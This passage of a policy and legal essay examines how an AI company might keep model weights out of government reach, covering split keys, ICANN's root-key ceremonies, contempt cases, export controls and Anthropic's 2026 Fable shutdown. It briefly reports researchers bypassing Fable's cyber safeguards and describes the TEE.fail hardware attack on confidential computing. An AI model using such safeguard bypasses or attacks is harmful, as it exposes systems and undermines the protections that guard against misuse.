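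Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. Splitting a key doesn't protect a model that is already running there, so Forethought adds kill switches that the leaders of all nine founding members would have access to. These are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once the project has built AGI. If each leader could act alone, any one of them could shut down the project, as could anyone able to threaten one of them. If several had to agree, a quick takeover might succeed before they reached agreement. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse, and mentions a milder version in which each member owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States would then keep the chips it owned, and probably a working model.

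Forethought chose the Five Eyes partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. That choice is sensible for a joint project, but it makes the five countries' decisions less independent. The United States would be one share short of unlocking the weights, and would need to persuade only one of the other four members, all of them its allies.

In Forethought's plan, governments agree to restrain one another, while a company that divides its keys is trying to restrain governments that have made no such agreement. Each keyholder in the plan is a state with its own police and courts, so an American judge could not use the threat of jail to make the Dutch government decrypt. The example company's keyholders are private people, and the company is trying to keep states from taking over their shares. A treaty could also oblige member states to leave each other's shares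 alone. The example company could put the same promise in its contracts with keyholders, but those contracts would not bind the British government.

Forethought's precedent, Intelsat, also depended on American consent. Intelsat was an international organisation, founded in 1964, that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says that the United States began with about 60% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%, which it could not get without some European support. It accepted this because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to build or permit ground stations. A company defying its own government could not offer that government a similar bargain. Forethought's plan is also only a sketch, and *The International AGI Project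 Series* (2026) describes most of the work as part of a line of research that Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue.

### The key to the internet's address book

A group of people from around the world has held keys for the internet's Domain Name System since 2010. The system turns a web address into the number of a particular machine, and an addition called DNSSEC uses digital signatures to let computers check that the answer is genuine. All those signatures ultimately depend on one root key. ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates the system, normally holds four ceremonies a year where people gather to use the root key to sign the keys below it.

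ICANN keeps the root key inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site has seven outside volunteers called crypto officers, and three of them must take part before anyone can use the key, according to the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) from IANA, the part of ICANN's operation that runs the ceremonies. Seven other volunteers hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and restoring a backup takes five of them.

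On paper, the United States can neither unlock the key nor block others from unlocking it. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists one American among the officers for Virginia and none among those for California, who come from Tanzania, Germany, the Philippines, Sweden, Iceland, Brazil and Mauritius. Americans hold two of the seven backup shares, and it would take three to block. In April 2020, however, three of the seven officers for Virginia lived in the United States, which was enough to use the key. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), a board resolution from the start of the pandemic, listed a ceremony with just those three as its second choice.

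But the officers' smart cards stay in deposit boxes inside a safe at the site, and each officer leaves with only the metal key to a box (RIPE NCC, 2020). IANA requires each site to contain everything needed to operate the devices, and its published policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card. The equipment can't easily move abroad either, because ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires the operator to be an American-owned California corporation and to keep its primary systems in the United States.

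IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes and then sign without the officers, if too few officers can attend and the ceremony can't wait. If the holders of the backup shares are unavailable, staff can create a temporary new root key. Drilling is slow but possible. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) describes how a safe jammed at the California site in February 2020 and a locksmith took two days to open it.

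Two months later, the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling, so ICANN had to hold a ceremony without them in the room. Officers sent their metal keys to separate staff members around Los Angeles, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. Seven people conducted the ceremony while the officers and anyone else interested watched online. They produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year. Myasoedov (2020), replying to the plan on a mailing list, warned that using the cards without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. ICANN's board worried more about having no ceremony, which it expected to cause widespread internet failures from July.

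The foreign officers can make it hard for a few dishonest employees to use the key quietly. They can't stop ICANN from using it, or the American government if it took control of a site and had a drill and some cooperative staff, but they can tell everyone that they weren't there. Damas, one of the officers at the time, described their role as providing accountability on the internet's behalf. An AI company that copied the ceremonies exactly would have witnesses abroad, but its foreign keyholders would have no real veto.

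To give them one, the company would have to let the keyholders keep their shares abroad and have no way around them itself. ICANN can accept having a way around its volunteers partly because it can replace the root key. It did so on October 11, 2026, and saw no sign of widespread disruption, according to ICANN's *2026 Root KSK Rollover* (2026). But replacing the key to a set of weights doesn't protect a copy that someone has already decrypted. And if three of the five keyholders lose their shares, the company can't open its encrypted copy or make a new one from it.

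ICANN also needs its key only a few times a year, whereas the example company's engineers work on a decrypted copy every day without contacting the five keyholders. The American government could ignore the keyholders and pressure the engineers.

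## What courts can do to the people and companies still within reach

Suppose the example company has retired a model and kept it only as an encrypted file, so no engineer has a working copy. An American judge orders the company to produce the weights in usable form. The American keyholder gives up her share, but the other four keyholders refuse, which leaves the company two shares short. The judge can't send marshals to Zurich or Tokyo, so she puts pressure on the company and its people in the United States.

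### Civil contempt and the defence of impossibility

Judges use criminal contempt to punish disobedience and civil contempt to force compliance, so a person jailed for civil contempt can get out by obeying the order. *The Dangerous Intersection of Bankruptcy and Offshore Asset Protection*, an American Bankruptcy Institute article, lists fines that grow until the person obeys, compensation for the other side, legal costs and jail among the tools of civil contempt.

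The side asking for contempt has to prove that the company disobeyed a clear order, but not that the company could have obeyed it. The company has to show that it couldn't, under a rule the U.S. Supreme Court applied in *United States v. Rylander* (1983). In that case, the Internal Revenue Service had summoned the president of two corporations to produce their records, and a judge held him in contempt when he didn't. The Court held that being unable to comply now is a defense, but that the person raising it has to produce evidence. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, follows the same rule.

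The U.S. Supreme Court also held that Rylander could not wait until the contempt hearing to argue that he had lacked the records when the judge ordered him to produce them. So while the government is still asking for the order, the example company would have to argue that it doesn't control the key. If it waits, it can argue only that it can't comply now.

According to the ABI article, some courts divide the defence into three parts. The company must explain "categorically and in detail" why it can't comply, show that it did not create the problem itself, and show that it made all reasonable efforts in good faith to comply. The first part would be easy, because anyone can check the proof that one share reveals nothing about the key. The second would be very hard for a company that had chosen its keyholders so that they could refuse.

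The law on criminal contempt is a little more lenient. The Department of Justice's *Defenses—Inability Versus Refusal to Comply*, a page from an archived manual for prosecutors, describes good-faith inability to comply as a complete defence. An executive who designed the arrangement to defeat court orders might still struggle to show good faith.

### Trusts that remove their owners

Wealthy Americans have tested this defence with offshore asset-protection trusts. The owner transfers money to a trustee in a country whose courts don't enforce American judgments. A duress clause ends the owner's power over the trust as soon as a court tries to get the money back. The owner can obey the judge by writing to the trustee to ask for the money, knowing the trustee will refuse.

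According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999), Denyse and Michael Anderson had such a trust in the Cook Islands. Their telemarketing firm sold $5,000 stakes in late-night television commercials for products such as talking pet tags and promised a 50% return within 90 days. The business behind the commercials was a Ponzi scheme. The Andersons' firm raised at least $13 million and kept an estimated $6.3 million in commissions.

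On April 23, 1998, at the request of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a judge ordered the Andersons to bring their foreign assets home. In May they faxed the trustee, telling it to return the money. The trustee replied that the order was an event of duress, removed the Andersons as co-trustees and refused to return the money, as the drafters of the duress clause had intended.

But the Andersons were also the trust's protectors, who supervised the trustee and had the final word on whether an event of duress had occurred, so they could have certified that there was none. When the FTC revealed this in court, they immediately tried to resign as protectors, which the judges took as a sign that the Andersons knew how much power they had. They had also withdrawn more than $1 million from the trust earlier to pay their taxes.

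The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding because the Andersons still controlled the trust. It doubted that losing control would have given them a defence, since the trust was designed to take control from them, but it left the question undecided. It also set an "especially high" burden of proof for people with such trusts, because their attempts to comply are likely to be "merely a charade".

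The Andersons spent about six months in jail. The judge released them in December 1998 but found that they were still in contempt. Jailing them doesn't seem to have brought back any of the money. In September 1999 the United States sued the trustee in a Cook Islands court, and about three years later the trustee settled for $1.2 million, according to the FTC. That was 6% of the $20 million the couple owed by then under an American judgment.

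Stephan Lawrence, a trader, fared worse. After the 1987 stock market crash, he fought the brokerage Bear Stearns in arbitration over a debt of about $20 million. Roughly two months before he lost, he put an estimated $7 million into a trust in Jersey, which he soon moved under Mauritian law. He added a duress clause in 1993 and an amendment in 1995 that barred him from ever benefiting from the trust. But he kept the power to appoint trustees, who could have made him a beneficiary again.

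In 1999 a bankruptcy judge ordered Lawrence to turn over the money. He named the court's bankruptcy trustee as the new trustee of his trust, but the offshore trustees ignored him. In *In Re Stephan Jay Lawrence* (2002), the Eleventh Circuit thought he must have known they would. It also decided the question the Ninth Circuit had avoided, ruling that even if Lawrence couldn't comply, he had no defence because he had created the impossibility himself. It didn't matter that he had done so before the case began, since he was expecting to lose the arbitration.

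An AI company could explain its motives better than Lawrence could. Splitting a key also protects weights from thieves and dishonest employees, and the company might have done it years before any government wanted the model. But acting early wouldn't be enough. The Andersons set up their trust almost two years before they joined the fraudulent scheme, and the judges still had little sympathy for them. The company would have a stronger case if it could show that it would have chosen the same keyholders to guard against theft alone.

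### How long a judge can keep someone in jail

Lawrence spent about six and a quarter years in jail, from September 2000 to December 2006. The contempt order also fined him $10,000 a day, enough to exceed the value of the trust in less than two years. He still had not turned over the money when a judge released him, after finding no prospect that more jail time would change his mind.

The Eleventh Circuit had required the lower court to keep checking whether jail could still coerce Lawrence into paying. If he was able to pay but never would, the judge had to release him. Someone who keeps refusing can therefore get out without paying, though it can take a very long time.

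Beatty Chadwick, a Pennsylvania lawyer, probably holds the record for time jailed for civil contempt. After his wife filed for divorce in 1992, he moved $2.5 million to an account in Gibraltar. He said the transfer repaid a foreign debt and she called it a sham, according to *Are There Really “Plenty of Shapiros Out There”?*, a law review essay. He went to jail in 1995 and was released in July 2009, still denying that he had hidden anything, after the judge concluded that jail "has lost its present coercive effect", according to 6abc's *Imprisoned 14 years in divorce case* (2009).

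Martin Armstrong, an investment adviser, spent seven years in jail for contempt over almost $15 million in assets that he said he didn't have, according to the ABA Journal's *Seven-Year Contempt Confinement Ends*. Tommy Thompson, who found a famous shipwreck, went to prison in late 2015 for refusing to answer questions about missing gold coins. He maintained that a trust in Belize had them. Fortune (2026) reported his release in March and noted that federal law generally limits jail for contempt to 18 months.

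That limit protects witnesses who refuse to give a court or grand jury information, including documents and other material. It might well cover an executive who withheld weights from a grand jury. It did not apply to Lawrence, because he was disobeying an order to surrender property.

In these cases, courts mostly could not reach money that a person had moved abroad, but they jailed the person at home. Model weights lose their value much faster than money, so foreign keyholders could defeat a demand for the weights by holding out for even two years.

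But the people jailed in this case would have much less reason to stay there than Lawrence and Chadwick, who stood to keep millions of dollars. The example company's chief executive would be in a cell to protect a file that belongs to the shareholders and that she can't open. The foreign keyholders might also give in to free her. An offshore trustee's business depends on its reputation for refusing, but a keyholder in Tokyo who has worked with the chief executive for ten years may not keep refusing for long once she is in jail.

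### Keyholders the company can instruct

If the keyholders are employees, the judge can also order the company to discipline any who refuse its instructions. The company could dismiss the Swiss keyholder that afternoon, but it still wouldn't have her share. Under the Andersons' trust deed, the property passed automatically to the remaining trustees when one dropped out, but her share is a secret number, which dismissal doesn't transfer to anyone. To issue a share to her replacement, the company would need the help of three existing keyholders, who could open the file themselves.

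A threshold scheme gives a company stronger evidence that it can't comply with a court order than any trust gave its owner. But the company's legal position may be no better, because the Eleventh Circuit doesn't accept even genuine impossibility as a defense from someone who created it.

Independent keyholders, who might be a foundation in Zurich and a law firm in London that don't have to obey the company, are harder to reach. A judge would look for any power the company had kept, such as a right to remove a keyholder or demand the share back. Lawrence's right to appoint trustees was enough for the court to rule against him. The judge would also doubt that any company had let outsiders lock it out of a valuable asset. The bankruptcy judge in Lawrence's case found it "impossible to believe" that he had given 90% of his wealth to a distant stranger and kept no control.

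This kind of structure can still work if the people a court can reach really have no control over it. In a later tax case in Florida, Arline Grant avoided jail by convincing the judge that she had no control over her family's offshore trusts. The example company would need contracts that gave it just as little control, including over what counts as duress. If its general counsel decides that, a judge can order her to certify that there is no duress, which the Andersons also had the power to do.

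### Fines and new managers

A judge can't jail a company but can keep raising its fines. The Bank of Nova Scotia paid a flat $25,000 a day. In 2023, when Twitter was withholding data from Donald Trump's account, a judge in Washington set a fine that began at $50,000 and doubled daily. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. If the example company held out under the same formula, it would owe $6.35 million after a week and more than $13 billion after 18 days, more than a year's revenue for a company earning $10 billion. An appeals court would surely step in before then, but few boards would want to rely on that.

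Courts can also appoint a manager, called a receiver, to take charge of property or a business. In *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Motion*, the FTC asked a Maryland court to hold three men in contempt for failing to hand a tract of land in Belize to the receiver it had appointed. A receiver running the example company could instruct its employees, waive its trade secrets and drop its appeals. Judges usually appoint receivers in cases of fraud or insolvency, and would probably hesitate to impose one on a solvent AI company because of a dispute over a file.

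The government might try to take control of the company by seizing shares. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that nationalisation was a risk (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that seizing the company could be surprisingly cheap. The Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes. For a company with 100 million ordinary shares at $2 each, compensation would be about $200 million, or $102 million for a controlling 51%.

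Anthropic plans to separate control from economic value much more sharply. One special share will let a trust appoint most of the board, and another will give a company owned by the founders 50.1% of the votes. Neither share carries any claim to Anthropic's profits or assets. Porcaro suggests the government might gain control by seizing those two shares, for far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic hoped to sell its stock. He concedes that the approach would be novel, courts might be sceptical, and engineers could leave. A president acting alone would also face the argument that only Congress can authorise such a seizure.

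New managers would get the example company's working models, chips and staff on the first day, but not the four foreign key shares. Independent keyholders could keep refusing to cooperate, and the retired model would stay locked. Employees abroad who refused would be defying their own employer, and their contracts would give them little protection.

### Visas

The government can put pressure on foreign staff without first showing that anyone disobeyed a court. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reported that Anthropic, in its October 2026 IPO filing, warned that its public positions on AI could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Anthropic listed this risk alongside investigations and licensing restrictions but did not identify any visa action that had happened, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags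 Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026). Lawyers have good reason to list every conceivable danger in such a filing, so the warning is evidence of what Anthropic fears rather than what the government intends.

Such measures could affect some of Anthropic's staff. Rahman counts 219 approvals for its workers between fiscal years 2021 and 2026 under the H-1B programme, which lets employers hire skilled foreigners temporarily. The administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a programme that some workers need for permanent residence. It has also proposed ending the 60-day grace period that lets foreign workers stay after losing a job. Without it, a foreign keyholder in San Francisco whom the company fired for refusing an order could have to leave the country almost immediately.

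Courts restrain some of these policies. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down a $100,000 fee on certain H-1B petitions in June 2026, and court orders were still blocking its collection in late October, according to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But the ruling came nine months after the administration announced the fee. Staff already in the United States could argue, as Anthropic successfully did before Judge Lin, that the government was retaliating against the company for its speech. A keyholder refused a visa by an American consulate has a much weaker case, because American courts seldom review those decisions.

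For the example company, visa pressure would work best on foreign engineers in Virginia, whose homes and children's schools are there. It would work less well on the four keyholders abroad. Barring the Swiss keyholder from the United States might make her miss some conferences, but it would also keep her out of reach of American marshals. The threat is more serious for a keyholder with a daughter at university in Boston. The company should probably ask about such ties before it gives anyone a share of the key.

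### An order with a 48-hour deadline

Suppose the order arrives at 9 a.m. on a Monday and expires at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. If it covers a model that is currently in service, the company can obey without the keyholders, so it can't claim that compliance is impossible. It must comply, win a delay from a court or face contempt.

If the order covers the retired model, the company's lawyers should spend Monday telling the judge that it doesn't control the key and asking an appeals court to suspend the order. The company also has to make a sincere request to the four foreign keyholders for their shares. If their contracts tell them to ignore any request made under a court order, the judge will give the company's letter no more weight than Lawrence's. The company would have to waive that clause, offer to pay for the keyholders' lawyers and perhaps send someone to London to collect a share.

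However, a sincere request might succeed, because the company needs only two of the four to agree. If each has a 10% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least two agree is about 5%. If a sincere call from the chief executive raises each one's chance to 50%, the chance that at least two agree is 69%. The executives are therefore most likely to unlock the model by making the same sincere effort that best protects them from contempt.

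The company may have no firm answers by Wednesday morning, because the order arrives on Monday night Tokyo time and each keyholder needs advice on local law. The Swiss keyholder has to find out whether surrendering her share would be a crime. Not having answers by then would help the company, since a judge is more likely to forgive people who ran out of time than people who refused, and might extend the deadline by a week or two.

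If the judge loses patience, fines can start on Wednesday, but jail would probably take longer. The Andersons' judge held several hearings and gave them three extra chances to comply before jailing them 55 days after his first order. The American keyholder should be safe once she hands over her share, because she has no power over the others. The chief executive and the general counsel are at greater risk, because they speak for the company and may have designed the arrangement.

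A government that needed the weights within 48 hours would be unlikely to rely on contempt of court. It would already have the American share and need only two more, which it could ask the British and Canadian governments to get.

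## Keeping and running model weights abroad under export controls

The retired model in that example was only an encrypted file. A company that wants a model to keep answering questions after an American order has to run it abroad, where whoever controls the building may be able to copy the weights. It also has to get the weights out of the United States legally. The Commerce Department can make this hard, as it showed in June 2026 when it treated even a foreigner's use of two models as an export.

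### Stored copies and running copies

A burglar or police officer who took an encrypted disk from Tokyo would get nothing usable, but a running copy of the model is exposed. To produce each word, the chips multiply the weights by numbers that represent the conversation so far, and ordinary chips need unencrypted weights to do that. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a large model. The unencrypted weights stay in the chips' memory for as long as the service runs, so a thief could try to copy them at any point during that time.

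Confidential computing reduces this exposure by using processors that isolate part of a machine, so that even its administrator can't read what is inside. The weights would arrive in Tokyo encrypted. The processor would then measure the software it had loaded and sign the measurement with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. A device under the keyholders' control would check the signature, compare the measurement with an approved list, and release the decryption key only to that machine. The landlord could still switch the machine off but couldn't copy the weights with ordinary tools.

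*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and the largest models hardly at all.

Confidential computing is much weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, American university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 that sits between a processor and its memory. They used it to extract the keys that Intel processors use to prove they are genuine, and secret keys from software running in the protected part of an AMD machine. An attacker with the Intel keys can make a machine pass its check while its protection is off, along with that of an attached Nvidia chip. Intel and AMD don't claim to stop physical attacks of this kind, and a government that has seized a data centre has time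 to carry them out.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are also American companies. They write the low-level software inside these processors and certify the keys, so an American order to one of them might weaken the protection in Tokyo or stop the machines there from passing their checks. Confidential computing therefore protects reasonably well against a dishonest landlord but poorly against the example company's home government.

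### Splitting a model while it runs

A company can also avoid putting the whole model in one place. A large model is a series of layers, each passing its results to the next, so the company can run the first few layers on one machine and the next few on another. But anyone who collected all the pieces, one at a time, could put the model back together.

Pluralis Research, a company that works on decentralised AI, proposed a remedy in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2025). Every so often, neighbouring machines change their pieces of the model in ways that cancel out. Suppose one machine multiplies a number by 2 and the next multiplies it by 3, giving 6 overall. After a change, the first might multiply by 10 and the second by 0.6. The result is still 6, but a thief who copied the first piece before the change and the second after it would get 2 × 0.6, or 1.2. Real pieces contain large tables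 of numbers, and the changes are random.

The researchers tested this on two small language models with roughly half a billion and one billion weights. Changing the pieces every 30 seconds added 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to memory use. After 10,000 changes, the models' predictions were almost the same as before. An attacker could try to retrain mismatched pieces until they fitted together, but this took at least 60% of the data needed to train a model from scratch.

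Those overheads are small, although the leading models are hundreds of times larger. The method also doesn't protect against someone who takes every piece at the same time, or against an order to a developer that trained the model in one place and still has all of it.

Distance adds a delay that rearranging the pieces cannot remove. If the example company put a fifth of its model in each of its five countries, the calculation for every word would travel from Virginia through Canada, Britain, Switzerland and Japan and back again, about 27,000 kilometres. Light in a glass fibre covers that in about 0.135 seconds. A 500-word answer would therefore take more than a minute, and 20,000 words of reasoning before the answer would add 45 minutes, not counting the time for the calculation itself. The company could serve many customers at once, but each would still wait this long.

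The split would also let any of the five governments stop the service by shutting down the fifth of the model held in its country. A company could keep copies of the pieces in other countries, but each copy would make it easier for someone to collect a full set.

### What export law says about weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use another covered item. They apply when an item leaves the United States, when it moves from one foreign country to another, and sometimes when it changes hands within a foreign country.

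Export controls can also apply when nothing crosses a border. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's own country. The rule doesn't cover showing it to American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Model weights probably count as technology under export controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the "cleanest fit" for these controls because they are the technology itself. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer executes and people can't read. Weights look much like object code. If a court treated them as such, a company could let its foreign engineers in California handle the weights without a licence, but sending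 the weights to Tokyo would still be an export.

Even if weights fall under the regulations, a company usually needs a licence only if the government has listed the item or objects to the destination or the buyer. The Biden administration listed weights in January 2025, in a regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers haven't published them) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. JD Supra, a legal news site, described the licence requirement as worldwide. The rule's exceptions favoured eighteen close allies, including Britain, Canada and Japan but not Switzerland, so the example company would have had the most difficulty with its keyholder in Zurich.

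The AI Diffusion Rule never had much effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a regulation that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally removed most of the rule, including 4E091.

As of December 2026, no entry on the control list names model weights, and a company can probably send its weights to an allied country without a licence. But the Commerce Department can quickly change that for a single company by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells the recipient that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The department doesn't have to publish the letter or ask for comments first. It has mostly used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

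Since 2020, the regulations have not counted sending or storing technology abroad as an export if it stays encrypted from end to end and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. However, anyone who would need a licence to send the technology also needs one to hand over a key that they know will let an unlicensed person read it. The example company could therefore keep an encrypted copy in Tokyo under most circumstances. Its five keyholders complicate this, because the exception also requires that no third party has the means of decryption. A single share of the key cannot decrypt the file, so the company has a decent argument that it still qualifies, but nobody seems to have tested it.

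The November 2026 regulation replaced controls on weights with tighter controls on chips. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, although many shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt. A company that moved its headquarters abroad could lose that exemption. Morrison Foerster notes that the regulation keeps the worldwide reach of an earlier rule, so the United States still controls many advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

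### The order to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities, and their report reached the government.

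Rozenshtein summarises the administration's account, given by former White House AI adviser David Sacks, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company refused. By one reported account, officials gave the company ninety minutes.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

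Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans, but kept its older models available. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the two models, also lost access to them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. Sacks said it made the model usable as a cyber weapon, while Anthropic said the technique mostly amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its faults. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, but when Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, all eight succeeded. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, but it is specific enough for others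 to check. The New York Times also reported that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading.

Lutnick loosened the order on June 26. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let an approved list of more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 with their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's own foreign staff work with Mythos again. The order had barred them for two weeks from the model that the government wanted the company to fix. Fable stayed blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

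He withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards before release, and to provide staff to help with the tests. It also promised to report serious ways around its safeguards quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work with the government on a voluntary industry standard.

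Anthropic had been doing some of this for nearly two years and supports government testing, so these terms were probably easier for it to accept than for a more reluctant company. Still, it had fought the Pentagon for months over two contract clauses and kept both, while the Commerce Department took only eighteen days to get a changed product and a larger role in future releases.

### A weak legal basis that no court examined

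Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. One allows "is informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

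The bigger difficulty is that using a model remotely may not be an export at all. When a customer in Toronto queries a model, the weights can stay on a server in the United States. Beginning in 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued opinions that letting foreigners use software or computing power remotely is not an export, provided they can't download the software. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the November regulation narrows this position without abandoning it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

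The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But Harvard Law Review notes that the bureau doesn't count potential access to technology alone as a release. Rozenshtein suggests more narrowly that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it helps someone build a cyber weapon. That could justify blocking some answers, but to ban all foreign use the government would need proof that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

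Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that officials wanted the models withdrawn for everyone but had no quick legal means of ordering that, which may be why the government chose export law. The Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to stopping it, and the president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes at least partly from abroad. Export law was available immediately, but it restricts access by nationality. It therefore cut off a French hospital's security team while legally leaving an American criminal's access untouched. The shutdown became universal only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones.

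Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with programmers in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

A future legal challenge would also be difficult. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on reviewing government agencies, so a company would have to argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. In the meantime, it would have to obey or risk prosecution. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in July that such letters need no sign-off from other departments. He also said companies now know that the bureau has tools "to limit the dissemination of the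 models" (S&P Global, 2026).

### Foreign keyholders under the same order

Suppose the example company gets a letter like Anthropic's, and its four keyholders abroad are citizens of the countries where they live. They can probably keep the key shares they already have, and they can still help the company at home. If the British and Swiss keyholders send their shares to Virginia and American engineers open the file there, no foreigner gets the weights.

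Almost everything else becomes risky. The company couldn't open its Tokyo copy for Japanese engineers without a licence. If the Swiss keyholder lost her share, sending her a new one might count as handing over a key. The British, Swiss and Japanese keyholders together have enough shares to open the Tokyo copy, but if they did, American prosecutors could charge them and argue that the company had given them the shares for this purpose.

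The worst effect is on approvals, if the company requires keyholders to test and approve each new version. Under the June order, a foreign keyholder would have needed a licence to ask the model even one question. Without one, she would have had to approve versions she couldn't test or refuse them all. The government could therefore stop most of the keyholders from inspecting the model without interfering with the threshold scheme.

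The company could choose American citizens living in London, Zurich and Tokyo as keyholders, since the order didn't apply to them. This would avoid relying on keyholders whom export law can shut out, but American courts would have authority over the new ones.

### Whether a whole company could leave

A company with parts this exposed might consider moving entirely out of the US. In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Anders Woodruff argues that the government would stop it. To escape American pressure completely, the company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, and Woodruff thinks the president could block nearly all of that without asking Congress.

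Chips are the largest obstacle. Taking them out of the country is an export even if the company still owns them, and the government can require a licence. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, but a leading developer would need to move millions. Most of those are in data centres that belong to Microsoft, Amazon or Google. If the company left them behind and bought new ones abroad, the United States could threaten to cut off the chipmakers' supply of American equipment and software.

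The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad. Woodruff expects this power to cover the company's funds and its weights. Any large international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to drop the company, which would then struggle to pay salaries. Cloud providers, shipping firms and advisers would face the same choice.

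Some of this is less certain than Woodruff suggests. The emergency powers law exempts "informational materials", and a company could argue that weights or a model's answers qualify. The Supreme Court has also ruled that the law didn't authorise President Trump's tariffs. Woodruff replies that tariffs are taxes, whereas the law was written to block transactions. That seems right, and the law fits his case better than it would have fitted a ban on Americans using Fable, because a company moving abroad has to deal with foreigners constantly.

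Woodruff argues that the US government could allow more sales of advanced chips to China and still refuse to let an AI company leave. Chip sales bring profits to American companies, he says, and the government can stop them later. A departed company takes its profits with it, and the United States can't easily make it come back. He also expects the departure to be front-page news for weeks, which would push even a reluctant president to act.

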